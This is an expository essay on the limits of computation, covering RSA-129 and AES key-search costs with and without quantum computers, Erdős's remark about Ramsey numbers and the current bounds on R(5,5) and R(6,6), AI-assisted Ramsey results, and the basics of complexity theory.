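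About 600 volunteers ran the search on more than 1,600 machines for just under 220 days and collected 8.4 million partial matches. A parallel computer spent another 45 hours finding combinations of these that might give the factors. The first three gave only the trivial answer, 1 times the number itself, but the fourth gave the factors. The decoded message was "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage".

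The whole job took between 4,000 and 6,000 mips years, or about 2⁵⁷ instructions. (A mips year is a million instructions a second for a year.) This can be compared only roughly with Rivest's 2¹¹⁰ multiplications because the units differ, but Atkins and colleagues also give a comparison on the same machine. With another new method, which uses elliptic curves, Rivest's imaginary machine would have a fair chance of factoring the number in two months. That is 240 quadrillion times faster than Rivest's estimate, and they attribute all of the gain to better methods. If Rivest did add a zero by mistake, the gain is still a factor of 24 quadrillion, or about 2⁵⁴.

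With the newer methods, the work also grows more slowly as numbers get longer. Nine more digits multiply the work by up to 180 with Pollard's method, but going from a 120-digit number to the 129-digit RSA-129 multiplied it by between five and seven with the quadratic sieve. In 2015 a program using a later method, the number field sieve, factored RSA-129 in about a day on rented computers, for about $30. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reports the factoring of a number for which Pollard's method could have needed 2¹⁹⁵ multiplications, more than the Sun-powered computer could perform.

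Atkins and colleagues concluded that it was probably better not to make firm predictions about larger numbers. The 1977 arithmetic was wrong by a factor of ten at most. The mistake was to assume that solving the problem would always take as much computation as the best method known at the time.

### How long a key has to be

Cipher designers use exponential growth deliberately. A cipher such as AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds very little work for people who know the key. Designers can therefore choose a key long enough that no machine they worry about could feasibly find it by brute force.

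AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. If the world's AI chips could test one key per operation, trying every key would take them 2²⁸ (about 270 million) years. In practice a test takes longer. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) uses NIST's estimate that a full search takes 2¹⁴³ elementary logical steps, or about 2¹⁵ per key.

The Sun-powered computer would easily have enough energy for 2¹⁴³ logical steps. If each step erases one bit, they use about as much energy as the Sun puts out in a ten-thousandth of a second. Sending the answer across the shell would take far longer than collecting that energy.

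A 256-bit key is beyond that machine too. At one erasure per key, trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys would take 2⁷⁵ years, or about 4 × 10²² years, far longer than the Sun will last. Riedinger (2026) calculates in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* that a conventional computer powered by all the light the Sun will emit in the next five billion years would have less than a 3 in 100 billion chance of finding the key, even if it ran at the temperature of the background radiation in space. Only the much looser limit from the Sun's mass, 2²⁹⁴ operations a year, would allow the search.

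These figures apply only to an attacker who tries every key. RSA-129 was a 426-bit number, but factoring it took only about 2⁵⁷ steps because the attackers used a faster method than testing divisors. AES keys can be much shorter than RSA keys because, after decades of trying, nobody has found a comparable shortcut for AES.

### Quantum search

A quantum computer can search faster than brute force even when there is no such shortcut. It can hold a combination of all N candidates, each with a number called an amplitude. A measurement produces one candidate at random, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. At the start all the amplitudes are 1/√N, so measuring immediately would be no better than guessing.

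Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm increases the amplitude of the right candidate in repeated rounds. Each round runs the test on the whole combination to reverse the sign of the right candidate's amplitude, then reflects every amplitude about their average. The sign change puts the right candidate's amplitude far below the average, so the reflection carries it far above. With four candidates, the amplitudes start at ½ each. After the sign change they are ½, ½, ½ and −½, with an average of ¼. Reflecting them about ¼ gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a measurement is certain to find the answer after one round.

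With N candidates, each early round adds about 2/√N to the right candidate's amplitude, and it takes about 0.79 × √N rounds to bring that amplitude close to 1. Because the square root halves the exponent, searching 2¹²⁸ keys takes about 2⁶⁴ rounds. Doubling that to 2⁶⁵ rounds would be enough to search about 2¹³⁰ keys, four times as many.

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that if the only way to learn about a candidate is to test it, no quantum algorithm can search N candidates with substantially fewer than √N tests. Each test can be run on a combination of all N candidates, but its weight across them adds up to 1, so over T tests at least one candidate gets a total weight of no more than T/N. The computer's final state if that candidate is the answer differs by at most about 2T/√N from its final state if there is no answer. The square root appears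 because amplitudes are the square roots of probabilities. Unless T is at least comparable to √N, a measurement cannot reliably tell the two cases apart.

The proof does not apply to problems with structure that an algorithm can use. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time, which is why a large quantum computer would break RSA. Using structure can also speed up an ordinary computer more than Grover's algorithm would speed up the search on a quantum one. A quantum search through every round trip of n cities takes roughly the square root of (n−1)!/2 rounds, but from about 21 cities on, Held–Karp takes fewer steps on an ordinary machine.

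### Whether the quantum gain survives in practice

Grover's rounds have to run one after another, because each starts from the state the last one produced. Splitting the search among K quantum computers leaves each with N/K candidates to search, which takes √(N/K) rounds. A million machines therefore finish only a thousand times sooner than one, and do a thousand times as much work in total. With ordinary brute force, a million machines finish a million times sooner than one.

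Each round of an attack on AES-128 also has to carry out the cipher. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* lists published designs for this, one of which uses 447,986 gates in 2,086 successive layers. With that design, a full search on one machine would have to run about 3 × 10²² layers in sequence, which would take about a billion years at a million layers a second.

NIST's estimate takes this into account by putting the number of quantum gates needed to break AES-128 at 2¹⁷⁰ divided by the longest sequence of gates the machine can run. A machine that ran 35,000 gates per second, one after another, could complete 2⁴⁰ in a year, so a year-long attack would need 2¹³⁰ gates in total, spread over a vast number of such machines. The more efficient design lowers this to about 2¹¹⁷. Both figures are well below the 2¹⁴³ steps of an ordinary search, but the quantum attack reduces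 the exponent by much less than half. *Quantum Circuit Realization and Grover Cryptanalysis of the Hybrid ARX-SPN Cipher GFSPX* (2026) gives a starting figure of 2²⁹⁸ for AES-256, which leaves 2²⁵⁸ gates if each machine again runs 2⁴⁰ in sequence.

None of these counts includes error correction. Quantum states are fragile, so a machine has to spread each unit of quantum information over many physical parts and check them constantly, which makes every gate slower and requires more hardware. *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, an April 2026 post by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, calls it a misconception that quantum computers halve the security of such keys. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, *Quantum computers are not a threat to 128 bit symmetric keys*, breaking one AES-128 key would take 140 trillion quantum circuits running in parallel for a decade.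 Together the circuits would carry out about 2⁸⁷ rounds, while a single machine that could run for long enough would need 2⁶⁴.

By those figures, a round takes about 250 microseconds. Suppose an ordinary processor tests a key in a billionth of a second, and an attacker has a million of them. Together they test 250 billion keys in the time one quantum computer takes for a round. The quantum computer catches up only when there are about 4 × 10²² keys to search, or 2⁷⁵, which would take either more than a year. A single quantum computer would therefore be no faster than the million processors on any search that could be finished within a year.

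Riedinger comes to a very different conclusion because he asks only what physics allows. A quantum search does not have to erase information at every step, so Landauer's limit hardly restricts it. He derives a separate minimum energy, which grows with the square root of the number of keys and shrinks as the search takes longer. At that minimum, a 65-megawatt quantum data centre could find a 256-bit key in less than a tenth of a second, and keys would have to be about three times as long to be as secure as they are now. But his calculation assumes that the machine can test all the keys in a single physical process, with no limit on its speed and no overhead for correcting errors. No future machine could use less energy than his minimum, but gate-based estimates are a better guide to what an attacker could build.

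## Erdős's remark about aliens and the Ramsey numbers

Cipher designers use long keys to make a search hopeless. Some questions in pure mathematics lead to much longer searches, even though the numbers in them are tiny. The best-known example comes from a joke by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Ronald Graham and Joel Spencer printed in their article "Ramsey Theory" (*Scientific American*, July 1990).

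In their version, aliens will obliterate the earth in a year's time unless we can tell them "the Ramsey number for red five and blue five", written R(5,5). Erdős thought we could probably find it in time with "the world's best minds and fastest computers". If the aliens asked instead for R(6,6), the number for red six and blue six, "we would have no choice but to launch a preemptive attack". Erdős was therefore claiming that the right people, using all the world's computers, could not find R(6,6) in a year.

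Erdős had already published a version of the joke himself in *Welcoming Address* (Erdős, 1985), his opening remarks to a conference on random graphs in Poznań. In that version, an evil spirit replaces the aliens and sets no deadline. Erdős also adds a third case, in which we are clever enough to compute these numbers without computers and so could ignore the spirit and tell him "just try and see what will happen to you."

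The story has changed in other ways as people have retold it. Wigderson's *Upper Bounds on Diagonal Ramsey Numbers* (2026) takes the alien version from a 1994 text by Spencer, in which the aliens are vastly more powerful than us and again set no deadline. Gasarch's *Paul Erdos On R(5) and R(6)* quotes the same wording. In Math Tourist's *Puzzling Groups and Ramsey Numbers* (2021), the spirit allows two years. The 1990 version is the one to compare with the one-year budgets.

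### Ramsey numbers

The Ramsey number R(s,t) is the smallest n such that any n people include s who all know one another or t who are all strangers to one another. We can draw each person as a point and join every two points with a line, red if the two people know each other and blue if they don't. An (s,t)-colouring is a colouring of the lines in which no s points are joined only by red lines and no t points only by blue ones. R(s,t) is therefore the smallest number of points for which no (s,t)-colouring exists. Frank Ramsey proved in 1929 that there is always such a number.

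The smallest interesting case is R(3,3) = 6. Ann, one of a group of six people, either knows at least three of the others or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows three. If any two of those three know each other, they and Ann are three mutual acquaintances. If no two of them do, they are three mutual strangers. The same argument works with acquaintances and strangers swapped, so six people are always enough. Five are not always enough, because if five people sit around a table and each knows only the two beside them, there are neither three mutual acquaintances nor three mutual strangers.

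The argument also works for larger numbers. In a group of R(s−1,t) + R(s,t−1) people, each person either knows at least R(s−1,t) others or is a stranger to at least R(s,t−1) others. In both cases, the group contains s mutual acquaintances or t mutual strangers, so R(s,t) is at most that sum. Since R(3,4) = 9, this gives R(4,4) ≤ 18. Robert Greenwood and Andrew Gleason showed in 1955 that R(4,4) is exactly 18.

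For R(4,5) the sum is 14 + 18 = 32, but the true value is 25. Brendan McKay and Stanisław Radziszowski established this by computer in 1993. Radziszowski (1994), in *Small Ramsey Numbers*, a survey that he last revised in April 2026, gives these values and bounds:

| | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 3 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| s = 4 | 9 | 18 | 25 | 36–40 |
| s = 5 | 14 | 25 | 43–46 | 59–85 |
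| s = 6 | 18 | 36–40 | 59–85 | 102–160 |

Outside this table, mathematicians know only three more exact values with s and t both at least 3: R(3,7) = 23, R(3,8) = 28 and R(3,9) = 36. The next value, R(3,10), could be 40 or 41.

### Counting the colourings

To prove by brute force that R(5,5) is at most 43, a program would have to check every colouring for 43 people and find five mutual acquaintances or five mutual strangers in each. 43 people form 43 × 42 / 2 = 903 pairs, so there are 2⁹⁰³ colourings, or about 10²⁷². R(6,6) is at least 102, and 102 people form 5,151 pairs, which gives about 10¹⁵⁵⁰ colourings.

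Both numbers exceed every budget at the five scales. The Sun-powered computer can erase 2¹⁸¹ bits in a year, so it would need at least 2⁷²² years for 43 people. Even the limit from the Sun's whole mass is 2²⁹⁴ operations a year. Counting colourings that differ only in the people's names as one would still leave at least 2⁷²⁸, because there are only about 2¹⁷⁵ ways to rearrange 43 names. A quantum search through all 2⁹⁰³ colourings would take about 2⁴⁵¹ rounds.

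Brute force therefore fails for R(5,5) as completely as it does for R(6,6). If Erdős had reason to be hopeful about R(5,5), it must have been because of the "best minds" rather than the "fastest computers".

In Scientific American's *Overthinking an Erdős Quote about Ramsey Numbers and Evil Aliens*, the mathematician Evelyn Lamb asked how much the increase in computer speed since 1990 had changed matters. She took Moore's law to mean that speed doubles every 18 months and calculated that computers had become 2¹⁷, or 131,072, times as fast. A computation that took a year in 1990 would then take about four minutes. But R(6,6) involves about 10¹²⁵⁰ times as many colourings as R(5,5), so she concluded that the speed-up was "a drop in the bucket" and that we would still have to fight the aliens.

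Lamb's figure of four minutes holds only if Erdős was right that a year would have been enough in 1990. The ratio of 10¹²⁵⁰ compares two brute-force searches that nobody would attempt. Lamb acknowledges that the number of colourings isn't the only factor and that there are ways to reduce it, though she bets that R(6,6) would remain insurmountably harder. Her comparison does show how little Moore's law helps brute force. Adding a 44th person to a group of 43 adds 43 pairs, so searching in the same time would require 43 doublings of speed, which would take more than 64 years at 18 months each.

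### Lower bounds need only one colouring

A single (5,5)-colouring for 42 people is enough to show that R(5,5) is at least 43. Geoffrey Exoo produced one in 1989, and nobody has improved on that bound since. A desktop can check the colouring in well under a second, because there are only 850,668 ways to choose five people from 42.

Finding such a colouring is much harder. Erdős had shown in 1946 that some such colourings must exist, though he did not find any. Suppose we colour each line between eleven people by tossing a coin. Any five of them have ten lines between them, and the chance that all ten get the same colour is 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. There are 462 groups of five, so the average number of single-coloured groups is 462/512. Since the average is less than one, some colouring must have none, so R(5,5) is at least 12.

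For 42 people the same average is about 1,660. Exoo's colouring has none, so it is very far from a typical random one. Good colourings of this size are often highly structured. Many search programs start by placing the people in a circle and letting distance alone determine which pairs know each other, then repair the resulting colouring.

### Upper bounds have to rule out every colouring

To prove an upper bound, one must show that no suitable colouring exists, and the best proofs use smaller Ramsey numbers. In a (5,5)-colouring, no four of a person's acquaintances can all know one another, since that person would make a fifth, and no five of them can all be strangers to one another. The acquaintances therefore form a (4,5)-colouring, and because R(4,5) = 25, there are at most 24 of them. The same argument with the colours swapped shows that the person has at most 24 strangers. The whole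 group has at most 1 + 24 + 24 = 49 people, so R(5,5) ≤ 50.

McKay and Radziszowski lowered the upper bound on R(5,5) to 49 in 1997, and Vigleik Angeltveit and McKay later lowered it to 48. *R(5,5) ≤ 46* (Angeltveit and McKay, 2024) summarises the proof of 48 before lowering the bound to 46.

With 48 people, each person has 47 others to know or not know, and so has either 24 acquaintances or 24 strangers. We can assume at least half the people have 24 acquaintances, since otherwise we swap the colours. Those people cannot all be strangers to one another, so two of them, say Ann and Bob, know each other. Ann's 24 acquaintances form a (4,5)-colouring, and so do Bob's, and the two groups overlap in the people who know both.

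Angeltveit and McKay had a complete catalogue of the 352,366 (4,5)-colourings for 24 people. Their program took two of these, laid one over the other so that the shared acquaintances matched, and looked for ways to colour the missing lines. They call this gluing along an edge. If Ann and Bob have 11 acquaintances in common, then 12 other people know Ann but not Bob and 12 know Bob but not Ann, which leaves the 144 lines between these two groups to colour. About 2 trillion gluings produced a manageable number of solutions, and none could be extended by even one person, so no (5,5)-colouring for 48 people exists.

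### From 48 to 46

The same method would not have worked for 46 people. Each person could have from 21 to 24 acquaintances, and Angeltveit and McKay estimate that there are about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ (4,5)-colourings for 21 people alone, so they needed a way to ignore nearly all of these.

They found it in an equation that comes from counting groups of three people. Take any colouring for n people. For each person, let d be the number of acquaintances, p the number of pairs of those acquaintances who know each other, and q the number of pairs of that person's strangers who know each other. Now work out

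q − p − ½d(n − 2d)

for everyone and add up the results. The total is always zero. At the table of five, for example, each person has two acquaintances who don't know each other and two strangers who do, so everyone contributes 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.

In a (5,5)-colouring for 46 people, each ordinary person would contribute at least 1 to the total. If everyone were ordinary, the total would be at least 46, but it has to be zero. So some people must have either exceptional acquaintances, among whom unusually many pairs know each other, or exceptional strangers, among whom unusually many pairs don't. For a group of 24 acquaintances, "unusually many" means at least 127 of the 276 pairs.

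Very few (4,5)-colourings are exceptional in this sense: 4,428 for 24 people, 340,699 for 23, 31,109 for 22 and 31 for 21. That makes 376,267, in place of more than 5 × 10¹⁷. Angeltveit and McKay used linear programming to help work out how many exceptional people there must be and how they must be connected. This showed that they needed to glue only some pairs of exceptional colourings.

The two men then did the computation separately, using different methods because programmers who implement the same algorithm tend to make mistakes in the same places. Angeltveit's gluings produced 8,485,247 colourings for 37 people, none of which extended to 38. McKay started with about 12 million overlapping pairs and gave many of them to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. Only 15,248 pairs were still possible after the first round, 17 after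 the second and none after the third.

Angeltveit's version took about 30 years of CPU time, half to find the exceptional colourings and half to glue them. McKay's took about 50 more. About 11,000 processor cores could do 30 CPU-years of work in a day. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer, has nearly 14 million cores and would need little more than a minute if the work split perfectly among them. At five billion steps a second, 30 CPU-years is about 2⁶² steps, which a desktop could do within a year. Checking every colouring for 46 people would have meant checking 2¹⁰³⁵ colourings.

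### Is R(5,5) equal to 43?

Most of the evidence suggests that R(5,5) is 43. McKay and Radziszowski conjectured this in 1997, along with the claim that there are exactly 656 (5,5)-colourings for 42 people. Radziszowski calls the evidence for the conjecture strong. If a colouring for 43 people existed, leaving out any one person would give a colouring for 42. We can therefore check whether each known colouring for 42 people can be extended to 43.

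In a self-published project that nobody has peer-reviewed, cahlen reports that a SAT solver checked all 656 colourings in three seconds and found that none could be extended. For Exoo's colouring, cahlen also tried all 2⁴² ways for a new person to know or not know the other 42, which took 130 seconds on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. If these results are right, any colouring for 43 people must contain colourings for 42 that are missing from the list. Such missing colourings seem unlikely after so much searching, but nobody has proved that the list is complete.

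There is also a false claim on the web that R(5,5) = 50. Radziszowski notes that some authors still cite it, even though others have refuted it more than once.

To prove the conjecture, someone would have to rule out 45, 44 and 43 people. Angeltveit and McKay believe that this will need new theory, because their method would take an excessive amount of computer time. They don't say how much, but we can make a rough estimate for the simpler method that they used for 48. With 43 people, everyone has at least 21 acquaintances or at least 21 strangers, so that method would need a catalogue of the (4,5)-colourings for 21 to 24 people. For 48 people, the number of gluings was about 16 times the square of the number of colourings in the catalogue. If that ratio stays the same, we get:

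| To prove that R(5,5) is at most | Sizes in the catalogue | Colourings | Gluings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 24 | 352,366 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 46 | 23 and 24 | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 10²³ |
| 44 | 22 to 24 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10³¹ |
| 43 | 21 to 24 | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10³⁶ |

The last figure is about 2¹²². The world's AI chips, which can perform 2¹⁰⁰ operations a year, would need four million years even if each gluing took a single operation. The Sun-powered computer could perform about 2⁵⁹ erasures for each gluing and might well finish. The actual amount of computation would be higher, because smaller groups leave more of the colouring blank and each gluing then has far more solutions.

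Better mathematics can greatly reduce such estimates, as the row for 46 shows. The simpler method would have taken about 10²³ gluings, while McKay's version of the new one began with 12 million, fewer by a factor of about 10¹⁶. Another reduction of that size would bring the last row down to about 5 × 10²⁰ gluings. At a second each, which is roughly what McKay's solver averaged, a billion cores would still need about 16,000 years.

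More recently, Angeltveit (2026) solved an easier problem that lies between R(4,5) and R(5,5). *An Exact Value for the Ramsey Number R(K₅, K₅ − e)* asks how many people are needed to guarantee either five mutual acquaintances or five people among whom at most one pair know each other. Mathematicians knew that the answer was between 30 and 33, and he used a few months of CPU time to prove that it is 30. He chose this problem because R(5,5) is "out of reach with current methods".

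### R(6,6)

Older sources put R(6,6) between 102 and 165. Angeltveit and McKay have since lowered the upper bound to 160, in work they have not formally published. The lower bound is still 102, which leaves 59 possible values, compared with four for R(5,5).

Mathematicians have derived upper bounds on R(6,6) from results about smaller Ramsey numbers. By a general theorem, R(6,6) is at most 4 × R(4,6) + 2. This gave 166 when the best upper bound on R(4,6) was 41, and gives 162 with today's bound of 40. This approach doesn't require a search through (6,6)-colourings, but nobody expects such theorems to give the exact value.

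Gluing would need catalogues that do not exist. In a (6,6)-colouring, each person's acquaintances form a (5,6)-colouring. To show that R(6,6) is 102, we would have to rule out (6,6)-colourings for 102 people. Each person in such a colouring would have at least 51 acquaintances or at least 51 strangers, so the catalogue would have to list the (5,6)-colourings for 51 or more people. We don't know how many people these colourings can include, because R(5,6) could be anything from 59 to 85.

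The usual way to build a catalogue is to add one person at a time, which would become impractical long before 51. Every (4,5)-colouring is also a (5,6)-colouring, because a colouring that avoids the smaller groups also avoids the larger ones. There are about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ (4,5)-colourings, none for more than 24 people, and a program would have to work through all of these and a great many others. For their R(5,5) proof, Angeltveit and McKay began with the exact value of R(4,5) and a full list of its largest colourings. The equivalent information for R(6,6) is not available, so R(5,6) would probably have to be solved first.

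### What AI systems have added

AI systems have improved several lower bounds, where a program only has to find one good colouring. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones. AlphaEvolve wrote programs to search for colourings, ran them, and scored each by the size of the valid colouring it found, or four times that size if the colouring beat the record. A program could also earn a small bonus for a larger colouring that was nearly valid, which gave the system something to improve on when it was stuck.

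The first version of their paper, in March 2026, raised five lower bounds by one each: R(3,13) to 61, R(3,18) to 100, R(4,13) to 139, R(4,14) to 148 and R(4,15) to 159. The current version raises four more, with the largest gain for R(4,19), from 213 to 219. AlphaEvolve also matched every Ramsey number whose exact value is known, although for R(3,3) and R(3,4) the language model reproduced the colourings from memory. Each program seemed to work only for the number it was written for. Nagda and colleagues report nothing for R(5,5) or R(6,6), and they note that upper bounds need a fundamentally different approach.

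General-purpose models can now do this kind of search with little help. *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (October 2026) raises the lower bound for R(6,8) from 134 to 135 and for R(8,10) from 343 to 345. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote and ran the search code, first on a workstation and later on up to 76 cores, while the human author set goals and suggested strategies. The search found the first improved colouring for R(8,10) in under two hours. Radziszowski had described the old bound for R(6,8) in his survey as weak-looking but not easy to improve.

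Language models have also helped with proofs. In *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs*, Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues (2026) studied colourings in which changing the colour of any single line creates a forbidden group. They combined a SAT solver with code from language models to find infinite families of these colourings, which answered a question from 1982. They also had language models write proofs that a computer could check.

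The most important of these results concerns how the Ramsey number R(s,t) grows when s is fixed and t increases. Erdős and George Szekeres proved in 1935 that it grows no faster than t^(s−1). For s of 5 or more, the best lower bound was roughly t^((s+1)/2), which Spencer found in 1977. In the address where he told the joke about the spirit, Erdős said he was sure that the true rate was close to the upper bound, and Bradač (2026) proves this in *Off-diagonal Ramsey numbers*.

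Bradač begins with the fact that in three-dimensional space, at most three directions can all be at right angles to one another. In higher dimensions the limit is larger. If points stand for directions and lines join those at right angles, then no large group of points can have every pair joined. Bradač uses a related property to build a very large graph of this kind, then keeps a random selection of its points so that no large groups without lines remain either.

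Bradač's first version, posted in May 2026, gave a lower bound of about t^(s−2). Macdonald (2026), in *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos*, reports that OpenAI researchers contacted him shortly afterwards. One of their internal models had found an argument, based on his ideas, that raised the exponent to s − 1. For s = 6, the lower bound had been about t^3.5. Bradač raised it to t⁴, and the model's argument raised it to t⁵, which matches the upper bound apart from powers of log t. Spencer called the work "a tremendous breakthrough". Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, remarks that one would have expected such an improvement to be hard.

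None of this helps determine R(5,5) or R(6,6). The theorem contains an unspecified constant for each s, so it describes what happens as t becomes very large but gives no useful bound for any particular small case. According to Wigderson, finding a formula that gives R(5,5), R(6,6) and the rest exactly "currently seems completely hopeless".

### Was Erdős right?

Erdős was too optimistic about R(5,5), at least in 1990. Nobody yet knew R(4,5), on which all the later upper bounds for R(5,5) depend, so humanity would have had to spend part of its year finding it. Computers have since become vastly faster and the methods much better, but R(5,5) is still known only to be between 43 and 46.

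On the other hand, nobody has tried what the remark describes. The two computations behind the bound of 46 together took 80 CPU-years, or about 2⁶³ steps. Even if the world's AI chips managed only 2⁹⁰ useful operations in a year, that would be about a hundred million times as much computation, but still not enough for the known methods. A year might suffice if the world's mathematicians found a much bigger shortcut than the one that lowered the bound from 48 to 46, but the remark's "probably" still seems too strong.

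All this assumes that we have to prove our answer. If the aliens only wanted the right number for R(5,5), we could say 43 today and would very likely survive. We have no comparable guess for R(6,6).

Erdős's judgement of R(6,6) has held up much better. No known method comes close to computing it, even on a Sun-powered computer. But his judgement rests on the methods we know, and nobody has proved that the computation must be long. Complexity theory cannot prove this for a single number, because a program that just prints the right answer takes hardly any time. A good enough idea might still make R(6,6) easy to find, and Erdős allowed for this when he imagined people clever enough to do without computers.

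## What complexity theory proves and what it leaves open

Nobody can rule out a quick way to find R(6,6), but complexity theorists have proved that no fast method can exist for some other problems. For the round trip and most other famous hard problems, they have only conjectures. In October 2026, two companies announced that one of the best-known of these conjectures is false.

### The main classes of problem

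Most of the theory deals with yes-or-no problems. The search for the shortest round trip becomes one if we set a target, such as 12,345 miles, and ask whether any tour is that short. Theorists group problems by how much time or memory a program needs as n grows:

| Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can solve the problem in polynomial time | Can we put these people in two rooms so that nobody shares a room with an acquaintance? |
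| NP | A program can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time | Is there a tour of these cities no longer than 12,345 miles? |
| NP-hard | The problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP | What is the shortest tour of these cities? |
| PSPACE | A program can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Is it true that for every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d, and so on, that meet these conditions? |
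| EXPTIME | A program can solve the problem in at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n steps | Does this program answer "yes" within 1,000,000,000 steps? |

It is easy to decide whether people can be split between two rooms so that no two acquaintances share a room, because placing one person determines where all their acquaintances must go. We put Ann in the first room, all her acquaintances in the second, all of theirs in the first, and so on. If two acquaintances end up together, no arrangement works. With three rooms, each of Ann's acquaintances could go in either of the other two, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

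NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "not polynomial". Anyone who has found a short enough tour can prove that it is short enough by adding up its n distances, but nobody knows an equally quick way to prove that no such tour exists. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve a problem quickly can check the answer without being given a proof.

PSPACE contains NP, since a program can try every possible proof in turn and reuse the same memory. EXPTIME contains PSPACE, since a polynomial amount of memory has only exponentially many states, and a program that returns to an earlier state loops forever. In the EXPTIME example, each extra digit in the number of steps multiplies the time by ten if we just run the program. The example looks easy because a billion is a small number.

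### Turning one problem into another

Theorists compare problems by translating one into another, which they call a reduction. A good starting point is 3-SAT, which asks whether we can make each of n variables true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Here is a small instance:

- x or y or z
- not-x or not-y or z
- not-x or y or not-z

We can turn this into a question about acquaintances. Each term in each condition becomes a person, which makes nine people. Two people know each other if their terms come from different conditions and don't contradict each other, so an x and a not-x are strangers. The question is whether any three of the nine all know one another.

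Three such people must come from three different conditions, and we can make all their terms true at once, which satisfies every condition. Here, y from the first condition, z from the second and y from the third all know one another, so making y and z true is a solution. Conversely, any solution makes at least one term true in each condition, and choosing one true term from each gives three people who all know one another.

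A list of m conditions gives 3m people, and a program can work out who knows whom in about 9m² steps. A polynomial method for finding m mutual acquaintances would therefore give a polynomial method for 3-SAT. This reduction shows that the acquaintance problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, but it does not show the reverse.

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability problems of this kind, and Richard Karp extended the result to many other problems. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

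Factoring and graph isomorphism are both in NP, though people sometimes say otherwise. To prove that a number has a divisor below some limit, we show the divisor. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points, and a list of matching names proves that they are. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for either problem on an ordinary computer, or shown that either is NP-hard.

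Factoring probably isn't NP-hard, because it also has quick proofs of "no". A complete list of the prime factors shows that there is no divisor below the limit. If factoring were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have quick proofs of "no", which few theorists believe. László Babai found a method for graph isomorphism that is only slightly slower than polynomial.

### A limit on every program

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that programs can solve more problems if they have enough extra time. Some problems take more than n² steps by any method but can be solved in n³. This result, the time hierarchy theorem, implies that P and EXPTIME are different.

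One problem in EXPTIME is to decide whether a program n symbols long answers "yes" within 2ⁿ steps when its input is its own text. We can solve it by running the program for 2ⁿ steps. If a program called Fast could solve it in polynomial time, we could write another program, Contrary, that runs Fast on whatever text it receives and gives the opposite answer. Contrary would also take polynomial time, and we could pad its text with blank lines until 2ⁿ was more than the number of steps it needs.

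Running Contrary on its own text leads to a contradiction either way. If Contrary answers "yes", it does so within 2ⁿ steps, so Fast must answer "yes", which makes Contrary answer "no". If Contrary answers "no", Fast must have answered "yes", which means that Contrary answers "yes". Fast therefore cannot exist.

The hardest problems in EXPTIME are called EXPTIME-complete, because every other problem in the class reduces to them. A polynomial method for any of them would give us Fast, so none of them has one. In 1972, Stockmeyer and Meyer combined hierarchy theorems with reductions to prove that some problems of real mathematical interest take exponential time or more, as they recount in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*. Researchers have since done the same for problems in logic, game theory and algebra.

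The proof does not depend on how Fast works. Fast could be a huge neural network, or a program that rewrites itself as it runs. As long as Fast starts from a fixed text, always answers correctly and takes polynomial time, Contrary leads to a contradiction. A proved lower bound therefore applies to any computer program, however intelligent. A more intelligent program might recognise that a particular instance is easy, but it still cannot solve every instance faster than the bound allows.

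The theorem doesn't cover programs that use random numbers and accept a small chance of error. Nobody has proved that EXPTIME-complete problems are hard for these programs too, but few experts doubt it. In Gasarch's 2019 poll of researchers, published in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, 98 percent of the experts thought that any problem these programs can solve in polynomial time is also in P.

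### Whether P equals NP

P and EXPTIME differ, so at least one inclusion in the chain P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME must be strict, but nobody has proved which one. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

The argument about Contrary doesn't seem to help here. It would require expressing arbitrarily long computations as round trips or 3-SAT instances of moderate size, and Stockmeyer and Meyer note that this does not seem possible with NP-complete problems. Other approaches have proved only weak lower bounds. By 2002, the largest number of logic gates that anyone had proved necessary for a problem in NP with n input bits was about 3n, and that bound has risen only slightly since. For a thousand bits, that is a tiny circuit of about three thousand gates.

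The case for P ≠ NP therefore rests mainly on decades of failure to find a fast method. Gasarch has polled researchers on it three times:

| Poll | Replies | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 9% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 9% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The last column doesn't show a growing consensus, although the third column seems to. The share of people who said they didn't know fell from 22 percent in 2002 to zero in 2019, perhaps because the online form steered people towards a yes or a no. Among people who had thought seriously about the problem, 99 percent said in 2019 that P and NP differ.

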